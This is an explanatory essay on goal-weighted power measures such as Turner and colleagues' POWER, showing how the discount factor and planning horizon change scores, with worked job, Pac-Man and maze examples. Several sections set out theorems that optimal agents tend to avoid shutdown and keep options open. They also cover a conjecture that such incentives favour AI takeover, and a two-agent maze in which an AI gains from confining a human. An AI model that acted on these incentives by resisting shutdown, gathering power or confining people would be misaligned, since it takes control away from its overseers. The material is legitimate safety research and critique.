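# How discount rate and planning horizon change goal-weighted measures of power

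## What a goal-weighted power measure is and where time enters it

A goal-weighted power measure scores a situation by averaging or summing how well an agent in it could achieve each of many different goals. Money raises the score because it helps with most goals, while physical restraint lowers it because it makes most goals harder to pursue. The measure follows the dispositional view of power in philosophy, which defines power as the ability to achieve a range of goals.

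Much of the formal literature builds on one such measure, called POWER. Turner, Smith and colleagues (2019) introduced it in *Optimal Policies Tend To Seek Power* to study whether artificial agents with very different objectives would tend to gather resources and avoid shutdown. Later work applies similar measures to people. For instance, *A Fair Objective for Human-Empowerment-Preserving AI* (2026) combines power across many individuals and over time into a single number. All of these scores depend on how much later outcomes count relative to earlier ones, and changing that weighting can make the same situation look powerful or powerless.

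### Goals, states and optimal value

Suppose a school-leaver does not yet know what kind of work she will want. Her situation in a given year is a *state*. The moves open to her, such as applying for a job or enrolling on a course, are *actions*. Each action leads to a new state, sometimes partly by chance. Turner and colleagues use Markov decision processes, in which the next state depends only on the present state and the action.

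A *reward function* represents a goal by giving every state a number. For someone who wants to work in a hospital, it gives hospital jobs high numbers and office jobs low ones. The school-leaver does not know her own reward function, so the measure needs a *goal distribution*, which gives probabilities for the reward functions she might turn out to have. The examples below use the simplest one, which draws a separate random number for each state, with every value between 0 and 1 equally likely.

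Time enters through the *discount factor* γ, a number between 0 and 1. A reward that arrives *t* steps from now is multiplied by γ^t, so at γ = 1/2 a reward one step away counts half and a reward two steps away counts a quarter. *Optimal value*, written V*, is the highest expected discounted reward the agent could obtain from a state for one given goal. The calculation treats each goal separately, as if the agent first learned its goal and then acted perfectly on it.

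Options raise the score because the best of several random draws is higher, on average, than a single draw. One random draw between 0 and 1 averages 1/2, the larger of two averages 2/3, and the largest of three averages 3/4. A person with three permanent jobs open to her can wait to see which one she values most, so her score averages 3/4.

### The POWER formula

Average optimal value is already a rough measure of power, but Turner and colleagues found two faults in it. It includes the reward of the current state, over which the agent has no control: if the school-leaver happens to love the job she is in, her score rises although she can do nothing more than before. The total also grows without limit as γ approaches 1. In a *terminal state*, one that the agent can never leave, average optimal value is 1/2 × 1/(1−γ). That comes to 5 at γ = 0.9, 50 at γ = 0.99 and 500 at γ = 0.999, for an agent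 with no choices at all. Their final definition removes both faults:

POWER(s, γ) = (1−γ)/γ × the average over goals of [V*(s, γ) − R(s)]

Here *s* is the state and R(s) is its reward. Subtracting R(s) leaves only rewards from the next step onward, which have weights γ, γ², γ³ and so on. Dividing by γ changes these weights to 1, γ, γ² and so on, which add up to 1/(1−γ). Multiplying by 1−γ then makes them add up to 1, so the result is a weighted average that stays between 0 and 1 if the rewards do, however patient the agent is. Without the division by γ, every state's score would shrink to zero as γ approached zero.

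Turner and colleagues also prove that POWER equals the best weighted average of future rewards that the agent can achieve, averaged over goals. The next step has weight 1−γ, the step after it (1−γ)γ, and so on, so the next step carries 90% of the weight at γ = 0.1 but only 1% at γ = 0.99. Evaluation is called *myopic* when γ is near 0 and *patient* when γ is near 1, and the two can depend on almost entirely different parts of the same future.

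A state's POWER changes continuously as γ goes from 0 to 1. If one state has more POWER than another at a low γ and less at a high γ (a *ranking reversal*), the two must therefore tie at some γ in between.

In *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*, Thorstad (2026), who criticizes the theorems that rest on POWER, describes power in this sense as being in a better expected position to achieve one's goals, and notes that those goals might be to benefit humanity or to drink green tea. This is different from power over other people.

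### Three states with numbers

Turner and colleagues calculate POWER for three states in a small environment, where a goal assigns each state a reward drawn uniformly between 0 and 1. We can think of the states as jobs and each time step as a year.

Suppose first that the school-leaver has a job she can never leave. Her POWER is then 1/2 whatever the discount factor, because that job is her only possible future.

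Now suppose she has a home job, can switch to a second job, and can stay in either for as long as she likes. She will settle in whichever she values more, so her POWER is 2/3, again at every discount factor.

The remaining case is the one in which γ matters. She can stay in the home job indefinitely, but the alternative is a posting abroad that lasts one year, after which she must come home for a year before going out again. Call the reward of the home job *a* and that of the posting *b*. If *a* is larger she stays at home and averages *a*. If *b* is larger she alternates, beginning with the posting, and her weighted average is (b + γa)/(1+γ). Both results fit one expression, (max(a, b) + γa)/(1+γ). The larger of two draws averages 2/3 and the home job averages 1/2, so

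POWER = (2/3 + γ/2)/(1+γ).

Near γ = 0 this is 2/3, the same as for two jobs she can keep. It falls to 0.611 at γ = 0.5, 0.588 at γ = 0.9, and 7/12 (about 0.583) at γ = 1. When γ is near 0, only next year counts, and the posting is as available then as a permanent job. A higher γ gives more weight to later years, including those when she has to be at home, which in the limit are half of all the years she spends alternating.

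The order of the three states stays the same at every γ strictly between 0 and 1. Only the gap between the posting and the two permanent jobs changes, from 0 to 1/12.

The permanent job with no exit still scores 1/2, which may seem odd for a measure of power. *Individual Disempowerment through an Advice Channel* (2026) objects more generally that POWER mixes control with expected luck, so a state that gives high reward whatever the agent does can score highly even though the agent controls nothing. In the examples here, every state's reward has the same average, so a plan that ignores the agent's goal earns 1/2 on average, and anything above 1/2 comes from choice. That baseline no longer holds when the goal distribution gives some states a higher average reward than others. Turner and colleagues acknowledge that if the only goal with any weight is to be in the terminal state, the terminal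 state has the highest POWER.

*Clarifying Power-Seeking and Instrumental Convergence* (TurnTrout, 2019), a forum post Alexander Turner wrote under his online name, gives an example with a delayed option. A school-leaver can go to college and then enter one of two careers, or go to trade school for a third. After trade school she can still go to college. If each school takes one step, careers are permanent, and each state's reward is drawn independently from a uniform distribution, the POWER formula gives college 2/3 at every γ and trade school 2/3 + γ²/12. For a myopic evaluator (γ → 0), the two scores are equal because only the next step counts and each school offers two options. For a fully patient evaluator (γ → 1), the route back through college raises trade school's score to 3/4.

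In the post's example, if every way of rewarding the careers is equally likely, going straight to college is best for two thirds of goals, even though trade school has more power. A high score therefore describes what an agent could do from a state, without establishing that most agents would choose to go there.

### Two meanings of farsightedness

A commenter on the post suggested that agents seek power up to the limit of their farsightedness. In reply, TurnTrout distinguished two senses of the word. In his theorems, farsightedness is the discount factor γ, and the agent always finds the optimal policy (the best rule for what to do in each state) for its goal and that γ. In the more intuitive sense, an agent is short-sighted if it can only compute what to do within *k* steps of its current state. He agreed that gaining power is a good rule of thumb for this second kind of agent.

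The *planning horizon* is the number of steps ahead that a calculation considers. A student leaving school may care as much about her life at sixty as about next year, but be unable to work out the consequences of a choice more than three years ahead. Her friend may foresee all the consequences clearly but give almost no weight to anything after next year. They might make the same decision today, but better forecasts would help the student with the short planning horizon and might change nothing for her friend.

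POWER counts every option that exists, including those the agent would never find. Turner and colleagues give the example of a lottery, where some policy has the reader choosing the winning ticket, but it seems wrong to say that the reader has the power to win. They therefore define a variant that replaces the optimal policy with the best one the agent knows. In their illustration, an agent can finish in any of five terminal states, two of which it can reach only by picking one particular action out of an astronomically large number. With uniform goals and γ = 1, an agent that acts at random scores 1/2, one that knows how to reach three of the terminal states scores 3/4, and one that knows how to reach all five scores 5/6. These differences come from what the agent knows, since γ and the environment are the same in all three cases.

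Published work often blurs the discount rate and the planning horizon. *Adaptive Multi-Horizon Reinforcement Learning* (2026) uses the term "effective planning horizon" where only γ varies. *POMRL* (2022) defines the same term as 1/(1−γ), but distinguishes the discount factor an agent plans with from the one used to evaluate its results. An agent with little data about its environment can do better under the evaluation discount factor by planning with a lower one. *Bridging RL Theory and Practice with the Effective Horizon* (2023) uses "effective horizon" differently, in relation to how much experience a learning algorithm needs, and calls the number of steps an agent must look ahead the "planning window".

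### Converting between discount factors, rates and years

Turner and colleagues call γ the "discount rate". Economists use that term for a percentage per period, written ρ here, where γ = 1/(1+ρ). A rate of 5% per step gives γ ≈ 0.952.

The *effective horizon* is roughly 1/(1−γ) steps, or 100 steps at γ = 0.99. *Making Deep Q-learning methods robust to time discretization* (2019) gives it as a rule of thumb for the span beyond which rewards have little influence. The rule is loose, since those 100 steps hold only about 63% of the total weight. *Nonparametric General Reinforcement Learning* (2016) uses a stricter definition, the number of steps that contain all but a chosen share of the weight. If that share is 5%, the horizon at γ = 0.99 is 299 steps.

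Neither figure is a length of time until someone states how long a step lasts. To keep the same preference when moving from yearly to monthly steps, one takes the twelfth root of γ. Keeping the same γ changes the preference drastically:

| γ per step | Length of step | ρ per year | Effective horizon | Weight of an outcome 30 years away |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | month | 254% | 10 months | less than 10⁻¹⁶ |
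| 0.9 | year | 11.1% | 10 years | 0.042 |
| 0.99 | month | 12.8% | 8.3 years | 0.027 |
| 0.99 | year | 1.0% | 100 years | 0.74 |
| 0.99714 | month | 3.5% | 29.1 years | 0.356 |
| 0.9662 | year | 3.5% | 29.6 years | 0.356 |

How much a discount factor of 0.99 reduces the weight of future outcomes depends on the length of a time step. An outcome thirty years away keeps about three quarters of its weight with yearly steps, but less than 3% with monthly steps.

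The two rows at 3.5% use the current rate in HM Treasury's *Discounting* (February 2026), the UK government's guidance on comparing costs and benefits that fall in different years. For the first thirty years, the guidance sets the discount factor for year *t* at (1/1.035)^t. (The Treasury uses ρ for only one part of its rate, the 1.5% that reflects time preference and the risk of catastrophe; the other 2% allows for people growing richer.) The rate may change, since HM Treasury's *Green Book Discount Rate Review 2026* (2026) contains the recommendations of an independent review of the government's approach to discounting. The monthly and yearly versions give any date the same weight, but their effective horizons differ by about half a year because the rule of thumb counts whole steps.

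Step length also affects POWER because the formula leaves out the current step's reward. This excludes a month of reward with monthly steps and a full year with yearly ones. An evaluator who cares about what people can change within the next year therefore needs steps shorter than a year, whatever the value of γ.

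## Survival and irreversible loss when the future is not discounted

Setting γ to 1 removes any preference for earlier rewards over later ones. The futures in these models never end, so any finite stretch of time makes up a vanishing share of the whole, and POWER depends only on the average reward an agent can secure in the long run. Someone who spends fifty years in a job she hates before moving permanently to one she loves has the same long-run average as someone who starts in the job she loves. (At γ = 1 itself the formula multiplies an infinite sum by zero, so POWER there means the limit it approaches as γ rises.)

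### The patterns an agent can settle into

Turner and colleagues describe the long run with *recurrent state distributions*. Each one gives the share of time an agent following a fixed policy spends in each state over an infinite future. To calculate it, they add up the discounted visits to each state, multiply by 1−γ so that the shares sum to 1, and let γ approach 1. POWER at γ = 1 is the reward from the best distribution the agent can reach for each goal, averaged over goals.

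The school-leaver with a home job and one-year postings abroad can only spend all her time at home or split it equally between home and abroad. She picks whichever option has the higher average reward for her goal, which gives the 7/12 found earlier for γ = 1.

A person with two jobs she can keep could alternate between them forever, but that never beats staying in the better one. Turner and colleagues can ignore patterns like this when they compare states, because they are not the single best choice for any goal.

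### Three results about the long run

Proposition 6.12 compares the POWER of two states at γ = 1. Suppose that swapping the labels of some states turns every useful long-run pattern available from state B into one available from state A. Turner and colleagues prove that A then has at least as much POWER as B for most goal distributions, however long the agent takes to settle into each pattern. Their Proposition 6.6 gives a similar result for every γ, but it also requires the discounted paths to match, a much stricter condition.

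"Most" here refers to a count of the ways to shuffle which states receive which rewards. For any goal distribution, at least as many shuffles give A strictly more POWER than B as give B strictly more than A. Suppose B is a terminal state, A offers two permanent jobs, and the agent's goal gives one of these three states a reward of 1 and the others nothing. B has more POWER if the terminal state is rewarded, and A has more if either job is. A therefore has more POWER in two of the three cases, although an agent that wants to be in the terminal state has no use for the jobs.

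A policy is *average-optimal* if it earns the highest possible long-run average reward for a given goal. Theorem 6.13 applies to two groups of patterns available from the same starting state. If relabelling turns the smaller group into part of the larger one, and no other useful pattern shares a state with either group, then for most goal distributions an average-optimal agent is at least as likely to end up in the larger group as in the smaller one.

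In the paper's main example, an agent chooses once between three directions. Going right leads to two states, and the agent can stay in either. Going left also leads to two states, but the agent can stay in only one and must return to it after each visit to the other. The third direction leads to a terminal state. With independent uniform rewards, the best long-run pattern is on the right for 47% of goals, on the left for 29%, and in the terminal state for 24%. The left is best less often than the right because both of its patterns spend at least half the time in the same state, so going left gains little if that state has a low reward.

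Corollary 6.14 applies this to a single state in which the agent could stay forever. If the agent could also stay forever in some other state, then for most goal distributions the best pattern is at least as likely to be an alternative as to be staying in that first state. With *n* such states, independent uniform rewards and no other useful patterns, each state is best for 1/*n* of goals.

An agent may still pass through a state it would not settle in. Turner and colleagues give the example of a robot that enters the middle of a room, where it could idle indefinitely. The corollary gives reason to expect that the robot will not stay there forever, but not that it will avoid the spot. An agent that enters a terminal state cannot leave, so average-optimal agents tend to avoid entering one.

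### Avoiding "game over" in Pac-Man

Turner and colleagues illustrate the corollary with Pac-Man. They keep the movement rules but drop the usual score, so a goal can reward any configuration of the game. In the position they discuss, going left kills the player and leads to a "game over" state that shows the final configuration forever. Other directions leave thousands of long-run patterns open. Going left is therefore not average-optimal for most goals, even though most of these goals are unrelated to the game's original score.

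The corollary shows only that average-optimal players tend to avoid this immediate death, not that they tend to avoid death in general. Each final configuration is its own terminal state, so the patterns that survival keeps open include later deaths with different final configurations.

The same holds for POWER. With independent uniform rewards, the game-over state scores 1/2. At γ = 1, a position from which the player can still reach any of 1,000 permanent outcomes scores at least 1000/1001, even if all of those outcomes are final screens too.

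A critic pointed out to Turner in an online discussion that the proof also needs the game to be predictable. If a ghost moves at random, the player generally cannot guarantee any particular final screen. A living player then cannot choose to spend all of the time in one state, so neither Proposition 6.12 nor Corollary 6.14 applies. Staying alive may still be the better choice for most goals, but these results no longer establish it. The paper acknowledges that irregular randomness can make the conditions of Theorem 6.13 hard to meet.

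### What still holds just below γ = 1

Because POWER is continuous in γ (Lemma 5.3), a state with strictly more POWER than another in the limit as γ approaches 1 also has more at every γ sufficiently close to 1. How close depends on the environment, in particular on how long the agent must wait before its larger set of options becomes available. When two states tie at γ = 1, continuity doesn't determine which has more POWER at lower γ.

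Less is known about behaviour when γ is just below 1. For any single goal, the set of optimal policies changes only a finite number of times as γ rises towards 1, so it eventually stops changing. But the value of γ at which it stops varies from goal to goal and can be extremely close to 1. An average-optimal policy can also waste any finite amount of time, which lowers its discounted return at γ = 0.999 but doesn't affect its average reward. Turner and colleagues leave to future work the connection between the probability that an outcome is average-optimal and the probability that it is optimal at γ just below 1.

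### Recoverable and permanent losses

Proposition 5.5 covers two states that can each reach the other in one step with certainty. If rewards lie between *b* and *c*, then

|POWER(s, γ) − POWER(s′, γ)| ≤ (c − b)(1 − γ).

An agent in the worse state can move to the better one in one step and then act as if it had started there. It loses at most one step's worth of reward, and that step has weight 1−γ.

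The school-leaver's posting abroad is a loss of this kind. At home she has two options for next year, and abroad she has only one, which is to go home. Her POWER is therefore lower abroad, by (1−γ)/(6(1+γ)). Compare this with the gap between having two permanent jobs to choose from and being stuck in one forever:

| γ | Upper limit from Proposition 5.5 | POWER lost by being abroad for a year | POWER lost by being stuck in one job forever |
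|---|---|---|---|
| near 0 | 1 | 0.167 | 0.167 |
| 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.056 | 0.167 |
| 0.9 | 0.1 | 0.009 | 0.167 |
| 0.99 | 0.01 | 0.0008 | 0.167 |
| limit at 1 | 0 | 0 | 0.167 |

A myopic evaluator gives the two situations the same score, because in both the person has one option next year instead of two. As the discount factor γ rises, the recoverable loss affects the score less and less, until only the permanent loss counts.

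The argument extends to slower recoveries: if recovery takes *k* steps, the limit on the difference becomes (c − b)(1 − γ^k). Suppose someone loses the choice between two permanent jobs and regains it after thirty years of assignments she has no say in. With yearly steps and independent uniform rewards, the loss is 0.160 at γ = 0.9, almost as large as a permanent loss. It falls to 0.043 at γ = 0.99 and 0.005 at γ = 0.999.

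Whether a loss counts as recoverable depends on how the recovery time compares with the effective horizon. In the limit as γ approaches 1, a loss of control that lasts a thousand years and then ends does not reduce measured power. A measure with γ = 1 is therefore useful for detecting permanent losses, but it poorly reflects the power of people who will not live to see the recovery.

### Why resource accumulation remains a conjecture

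Turner and colleagues only conjecture that when γ is close to 1, optimal policies tend to seek power by accumulating resources, to the detriment of other agents in the environment. They do not yet formally understand if, when or why POWER-seeking policies disempower others. In his doctoral thesis, *On Avoiding Power-Seeking by Artificial Intelligence* (2022), Turner claims to have proved that, under certain conditions, most goals favour keeping options open and staying alive. He only predicts that most formal objectives would give a highly intelligent AI an incentive to take over the world.

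One of the paper's lemmas shows why the step to resources is difficult. At γ = 1, a state's POWER is at least as high as the expected POWER after any action available there. The state's POWER already accounts for everything the action could lead to, so no action can raise POWER on average. If the agent can stay where it is, staying seeks at least as much POWER as any other action.

When γ is below 1, a single action can raise expected POWER, but by at most (c − b)(1 − γ), which is 0.01 at γ = 0.99 when rewards lie between 0 and 1. Losses have no comparable bound. As γ approaches 1, a player who can still reach 1,000 permanent outcomes loses about 0.5 POWER by stepping into a ghost.

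If someone is certain she could earn a fortune over the next few years, and could do so just as easily if she started later, then with very little discounting she already has nearly as much POWER as she will have once she is rich. But if the opportunity is about to disappear, passing it up may permanently lower her POWER. Turner and colleagues define POWER-seeking by comparing the available actions, so taking the opportunity would then count as seeking POWER even though her POWER stays about the same. A proof of the conjecture would have to show that passing up opportunities to gather resources often lowers POWER permanently, or that most goals require resources for some other reason.

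Thorstad (2024), in *What power-seeking theorems do not show*, makes the related objection that even if agents tend to preserve their options, it does not follow that they will take resources from people, let alone enough to disempower humanity permanently. He cites the philosopher Dmitri Gallow, who argues that disempowering people might itself close off options, for instance by leaving an agent with fewer others to interact with. Thorstad also notes that the theorems are compatible with an agent that seeks power by shutting itself down, if it regards shutdown as best.

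### Moves that lower POWER but suit most goals

The critic in the online discussion also proposed a counterexample that resembles a one-way street. A car can stop forever at any of five points or drive on to the next, but it can never go back, and the fifth point is a terminal state. With independent uniform rewards and γ = 1, the numbers are:

| Current point | Points still open | POWER | Goals for which it is best to stop here | Goals for which it is best to drive on |
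|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5 | 0.833 | 20% | 80% |
| 2 | 4 | 0.800 | 25% | 75% |
| 3 | 3 | 0.750 | 33% | 67% |
| 4 | 2 | 0.667 | 50% | 50% |
| 5 | 1 | 0.500 | 100% | none |

Each move forward permanently reduces POWER, but most goals require moving forward from each of the first three points. A driver who stayed at the first point to preserve her options would never use them.

Turner replied that the example is consistent with his theorems. For four fifths of goals the car stops before the terminal state, as one would expect from Corollary 6.14. Theorem 6.13 does not imply that staying is more likely to be optimal than driving on, because the two actions do not lead to separate sets of outcomes. A driver who waits at the first point can still reach all the later ones. He agreed that the example shows how POWER and the probability that an action is optimal can diverge, and that the paper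 should have explained the theorem's condition more clearly.

In the earlier example, trade school also has more POWER, although most goals favour going straight to college. Turner and colleagues attribute such cases to averaging. POWER is a mean over goals, so a large benefit for a few of them can raise it. The share of goals for which an action is best behaves more like a median and does not depend on the size of the benefit.

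An agent may have to choose between two actions that lead to sets of long-run patterns with no states in common. If one set contains a copy of the other, then for most goal distributions the action that leads to the larger set both preserves more POWER and is more likely to be average-optimal. Turner and colleagues think such choices are reasonably common where actions are irreversible. Death and shutdown fit this description well, since an agent that has shut down can reach none of the outcomes that a running agent can.

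An irreversible loss can lower POWER even when avoiding it is not optimal for most goals. Turner and colleagues discuss a robot in a room with a vase, which it can break but never repair. Suppose the robot can arrange the room permanently in ten ways with the vase intact and in ten with it broken. With independent uniform rewards and γ = 1, breaking the vase lowers POWER from 20/21 to 10/11, but an arrangement with the vase broken is still best for half of all goals.

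The critic made this point by swapping "intact" and "broken" in every goal. Turner replied that most agents might well break the vase eventually, and that he had claimed only that they would not break it immediately. The two did not settle whether even this weaker claim holds.

### Counting goals and counting outcomes

Thorstad also objects to how the theorems use shuffled goals to support claims about "most" goals. A person who meets an old lady might help her, mug her, insult her or murder her. Most ways of shuffling moral value among these four acts make helping the wrong choice, but nobody would conclude that a reasonably decent person is likely to harm her. Similarly, he argues, we can't conclude from the number of goals that conflict with shutdown that designers are likely to produce one of them.

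Turner and colleagues partly accept this. They note that some shuffles may be more likely than others in practice, and that designers usually try to specify a good reward function, though they think it may be hard to find one that avoids bad incentives. The objection matters less for the measure itself, because someone with evidence about what people want can base the goal distribution on it and calculate POWER directly, without shuffling.

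The other objection also applies to the measure. In Thorstad's Dreamland Problem, the designers replace the single shutdown state with Dreamland, a large network of harmless states such as counting different sheep. The agent can move freely within Dreamland but can never leave. If the network is large enough, it contains a copy of everything available elsewhere, so by the same theorems, entering Dreamland is optimal for most goals.

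Thorstad sees a dilemma. If a sophisticated agent would recognise that the states of Dreamland are all much alike, the number of states is not what matters, and the argument about shutdown has no support. If the agent would enter Dreamland, designers have an easy way to make it harmless.

With independent uniform rewards, a single shutdown state has a POWER of 1/2, while a Dreamland of 1,000 states, in any of which the agent can stay, has a POWER of 0.999 at every discount factor. If every goal instead gives all of Dreamland's states the same reward, its POWER falls to 1/2, even though the environment is the same. Raising γ to 1 makes permanent losses count in full, but the measured size of a loss still depends on which of the remaining outcomes the goal distribution treats as different.

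## Maze experiments that vary the discount factor

In 2022, Edouard Harris and Simon Suo calculated POWER for every position in a series of mazes. They used software from Gladstone AI, which Harris co-founded. Harris knew of no earlier experiments on POWER.

### One agent in a maze

A *gridworld* is a board of cells on which an agent moves one cell per step or stays put. A goal in these experiments gives each cell a reward drawn independently and uniformly between 0 and 1. For each sampled goal, Harris found the optimal policy by value iteration, a standard method that starts with a guess at every cell's value and keeps updating it from the neighbouring cells until the values barely change. Averaging over the sampled goals then gives each cell's POWER.

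On a 3×3 board, the centre scores highest. An agent there has more immediate options than one in a corner and is closer to the rest of the board. Harris separates these two advantages in a larger maze of 31 cells by comparing two junctions where the agent can move in three directions or stay. The far corner of the maze is at least ten steps from one junction, while every cell is within seven steps of the other.

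At γ = 0.01 the two junctions have about the same POWER. The next step carries 99% of the weight, so a cell's POWER is close to the average of the best reward within one step. With *n* cells to choose from, that average is *n*/(*n*+1), or 0.80 at these junctions, 0.75 in a corridor and 0.67 at a dead end. Harris's results rank the kinds of cell in the same order, with roughly equal POWER for all cells of the same kind.

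At γ = 0.99 the highest scores are in a few cells near the centre of the maze. As Harris varied γ between these two values, the highest scores moved from local junctions to central cells. He found a similar contrast on an irregular grid of 220 cells, although his post gives the lower discount factor as 0.1 in one place and 0.01 in another. He describes the effect as robustly reproducible, but his evidence that it holds across environments is anecdotal.

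### Why central cells gain from a longer horizon

POWER is easy to calculate under a simpler goal distribution, in which each goal rewards one cell with 1 and all others with 0, and every cell is equally likely to be rewarded. An agent *d* steps from the rewarded cell walks there and stays, earning a weighted average reward of γ^(d−1). If it is already there, it earns 1. A cell's POWER is the average of these amounts over all possible goals.

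Now take a maze of twelve cells, in which a junction has a dead-end cell on either side and a corridor of nine cells leading away from it. The table compares the junction with the third cell of the corridor, which is near the middle of the maze, and with the corridor's far end:

| γ | Junction | Third corridor cell | Far end of corridor |
|---|---|---|---|
| near 0 | 0.333 | 0.250 | 0.167 |
| 0.5 | 0.416 | 0.414 | 0.250 |
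| 0.9 | 0.760 | 0.821 | 0.658 |
| 0.99 | 0.971 | 0.980 | 0.956 |
| limit at 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |

The ranking of the junction and the corridor cell reverses at γ ≈ 0.51. When γ is near 0, the score depends on how many cells are within one step. When γ is near 1, every goal is worth almost the full amount, and the small remaining differences depend on the average distance to the rewarded cell.

Harris writes that POWER "concentrates" in central cells as the horizon grows. This describes the cells' ranking, since the gaps between their scores can become very small. In the twelve-cell maze, the difference between the best and worst of the three cells falls from 0.167 near γ = 0 to 0.024 at γ = 0.99. In Harris's maze, Proposition 5.5 limits the difference between neighbouring cells to 0.01 at γ = 0.99. His animation doesn't show the gaps shrinking because it rescales the colours in every frame, so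 the best cell is always bright yellow and the worst dark blue.

The differences in POWER between cells vanish as γ approaches 1. Turner and colleagues prove that POWER can never exceed the average, over goals, of the highest reward anywhere in the environment. For 31 cells with rewards drawn uniformly from 0 to 1, this bound is 31/32, or about 0.969. Every cell's POWER approaches the bound because an agent can walk from any cell to the one with the highest reward and stay there.

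### Does POWER always rise with the horizon?

In a footnote, Harris states that absolute POWER always increases with the planning horizon, by which he means γ, reasoning that optimal value increases with γ. But POWER also multiplies optimal value, less the current reward, by (1−γ)/γ, which falls from 99 at γ = 0.01 to about 0.01 at γ = 0.99. An increase in optimal value therefore does not by itself establish the claim.

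A different argument shows that POWER never falls as γ rises if the agent can stay in any cell. For any given goal, the agent could stay where it is and collect the same reward forever, so it moves only if the weighted average reward on the path ahead is at least as high. That average therefore never drops as the agent follows its path, so raising γ, which shifts weight from earlier steps to later ones, cannot reduce the agent's score.

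Even then, the score may not rise. With two permanent jobs, the school-leaver's POWER stays at 2/3. The score can fall if there are states the agent cannot stay in. For example, the school-leaver's POWER falls when one of the jobs is the one-year posting abroad, which she must leave even if she prefers it.

The exception matters for societies, where people hold many positions only temporarily. Changing γ can raise or lower a person's score, but it does not change her options, so the new score does not mean that she has gained or lost power. Comparisons between situations need to use the same γ.

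### A human and a dominant AI

Harris and simonsdsuo (2022), in *Instrumental convergence*, put two agents in the 31-cell maze, one representing a human and the other a powerful AI. They assume that the AI learns so much faster than the human that her behaviour seems fixed from the AI's perspective. For each of her possible goals, the human first learns a policy while the AI moves at random. The experimenters then freeze her policy, and the AI finds the best response to it for each of its own possible goals.

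The human's POWER measures how well her old policies work after the AI has adapted to them:

POWER_H(s, γ) = (1−γ)/γ × the average over pairs of goals of [V_H(s, γ) − R_H(s)]

Here R_H(s) is the human's reward in the current state, and V_H is the expected discounted reward from her frozen policy while the AI follows its own policy. Single-agent POWER uses the best available policy, but her frozen policy may no longer be the best. The score therefore measures the power of a person who doesn't adapt to the AI, and may understate what she could achieve if she did.

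The discount factor γ sets the weights in the human's POWER score, but it also shapes the policy she learned and the AI's response. Both agents have the same γ in every reported experiment, so if her POWER differs between γ = 0.1 and γ = 0.99, the results cannot separate the effect of measuring her over a longer horizon from the effect of facing a more patient AI. Separating them would require keeping the AI's discount factor fixed while varying the one used to score the human.

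The two agents' goals are independent of each other. Harris and simonsdsuo calculate both agents' POWER for every combination of positions and report the correlation between the two sets of scores. A negative correlation means that positions which are good for one agent tend to be bad for the other:

| Rule | γ = 0.1 | γ = 0.99 |
|---|---|---|
| Agents can share a cell | −0.54 | −0.32 |
| Agents cannot share a cell | −0.45 | −0.45 |

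Harris suggested that far-sighted agents may compete for cells if they all value the same few, though he thought it too early for firm conclusions. When the agents can share a cell, the correlation is closer to zero at the higher γ, which suggests the opposite.

The negative correlations in the first row are surprising, because the agents can walk through each other. They arise because each goal assigns a separate random reward to each of the 961 combinations of the two agents' positions, so the human's reward changes when the AI moves, even if she stays still. If each agent's goals concerned only its own position, neither agent could affect the other's reward, and the correlation would be zero.

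Under the second rule, the agents can't share a cell, so they can also block each other's way. At γ = 0.1, both lose POWER when they are next to each other. In one comparison, the human stays in the same place while the AI is either beside her in a corridor or further away at a junction. When they can share a cell, she has more POWER with the AI beside her (0.680 against 0.653) because the AI has fewer options in the corridor. When they can't, she has less POWER with it beside her (0.640 against 0.651) because it blocks one of her exits.

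### Confinement in a corridor

At γ = 0.99 the no-sharing rule has a different effect, which appears in a dead-end corridor in the maze's upper right corner. The human has much less POWER in two of the corridor's cells when the AI is close enough to block the way out. The AI has its highest POWER in exactly these situations.

The AI's POWER is highest two steps away from the position where it could block the human. In a reply to a commenter, Harris explained that the AI would have to stand at the mouth of the corridor to confine her, which would restrict its own movement. It gains from being able to confine her, but generally prefers to keep its options open. High POWER for the AI therefore doesn't imply that it will usually confine the human.

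A single-agent calculation shows why the horizon matters so much for confinement. Suppose an obstacle permanently restricts someone at the inner end of a corridor to its last two cells. With independent uniform rewards, her POWER is 2/3 at every γ. If the corridor were open, her POWER would still be about 2/3 near γ = 0, because she could reach only two cells within one step, but it would rise to 0.969 near γ = 1. A patient evaluator would therefore find that confinement reduces her POWER by about 0.30, a loss that a myopic evaluator would miss.

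Harris and simonsdsuo report that the AI's advantage from blocking appeared fairly abruptly somewhere above γ = 0.9. This surprised them, and they recommend further work on sudden changes at high discount factors. They did not publish the data from this part of the sweep. Part of the abruptness may come from plotting the results against γ. The effective horizon grows from 10 steps at γ = 0.9 to 100 at γ = 0.99, so a gradual change with horizon would look sudden.

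The correlations are a poor measure of the danger of confinement. With the no-sharing rule, the correlation is −0.45 at both discount factors, although at one the agents mainly avoid crowding each other and at the other the AI benefits from being able to trap the human. A correlation also does not measure how much POWER the human loses.

Harris and simonsdsuo say that their conclusions rest on anecdotal examples and that they had room to describe only a few of the hundreds of experiments they ran. In early tests, the results depended fairly strongly on how the AI behaved while the human was learning. If the AI followed a fixed routine during that time instead of moving at random, the human tended to cope less well once the AI had adapted to her.

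Gladstone AI later released its software as POWERplay, an open-source toolchain that includes commands to reproduce every figure in the series. The company expected that a graduate student with some Python experience could start reproducing the experiments within an hour. No independent group appears to have published a replication. Replication is less important for the single-agent pattern, which follows largely from the definition of POWER, than for the two-agent findings, which depend on more assumptions. Rerunning the same code would not test whether the two-agent findings hold in other mazes or with other ways of training the human.

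### What a maze leaves out

Someone who takes a wrong turn in a maze can walk back, so every difference in POWER between positions is recoverable, except in the corridor case. A society also suffers irreversible losses, such as deaths.

A commenter asked Harris whether babies would have more power than adults on this definition, since every decision in a finite life rules something out. Harris thought so, and suggested testing it by adding a "death" state that the agent enters after a fixed number of turns. The answer would depend on γ. As γ approaches 1, with independent uniform rewards, the baby's and the adult's scores would both approach 1/2, because they spend almost all of the infinite future in the same terminal state. Near γ = 0, only their options for the next step would count. The baby's longer life could give it an advantage only between these extremes.

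The agents in the single-agent experiments also know the whole map. A real person may know which jobs she could take next month but have little idea which careers will exist in thirty years or how to enter them. POWER overstates what she can do because it includes options she would never find. This error is likely to grow with γ, since a higher γ gives more weight to the distant future, which people understand least.

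Finally, the experiments spread goals evenly over cells. If half of all goals in the twelve-cell maze instead reward one of the two dead ends beside the junction, and the rest are spread evenly over the other ten cells, the junction has more POWER than the third corridor cell at every γ below 1. The reversal at 0.51 then disappears. Harris and simonsdsuo list other reward distributions for future work, because real-world rewards are sparser and often follow power laws.

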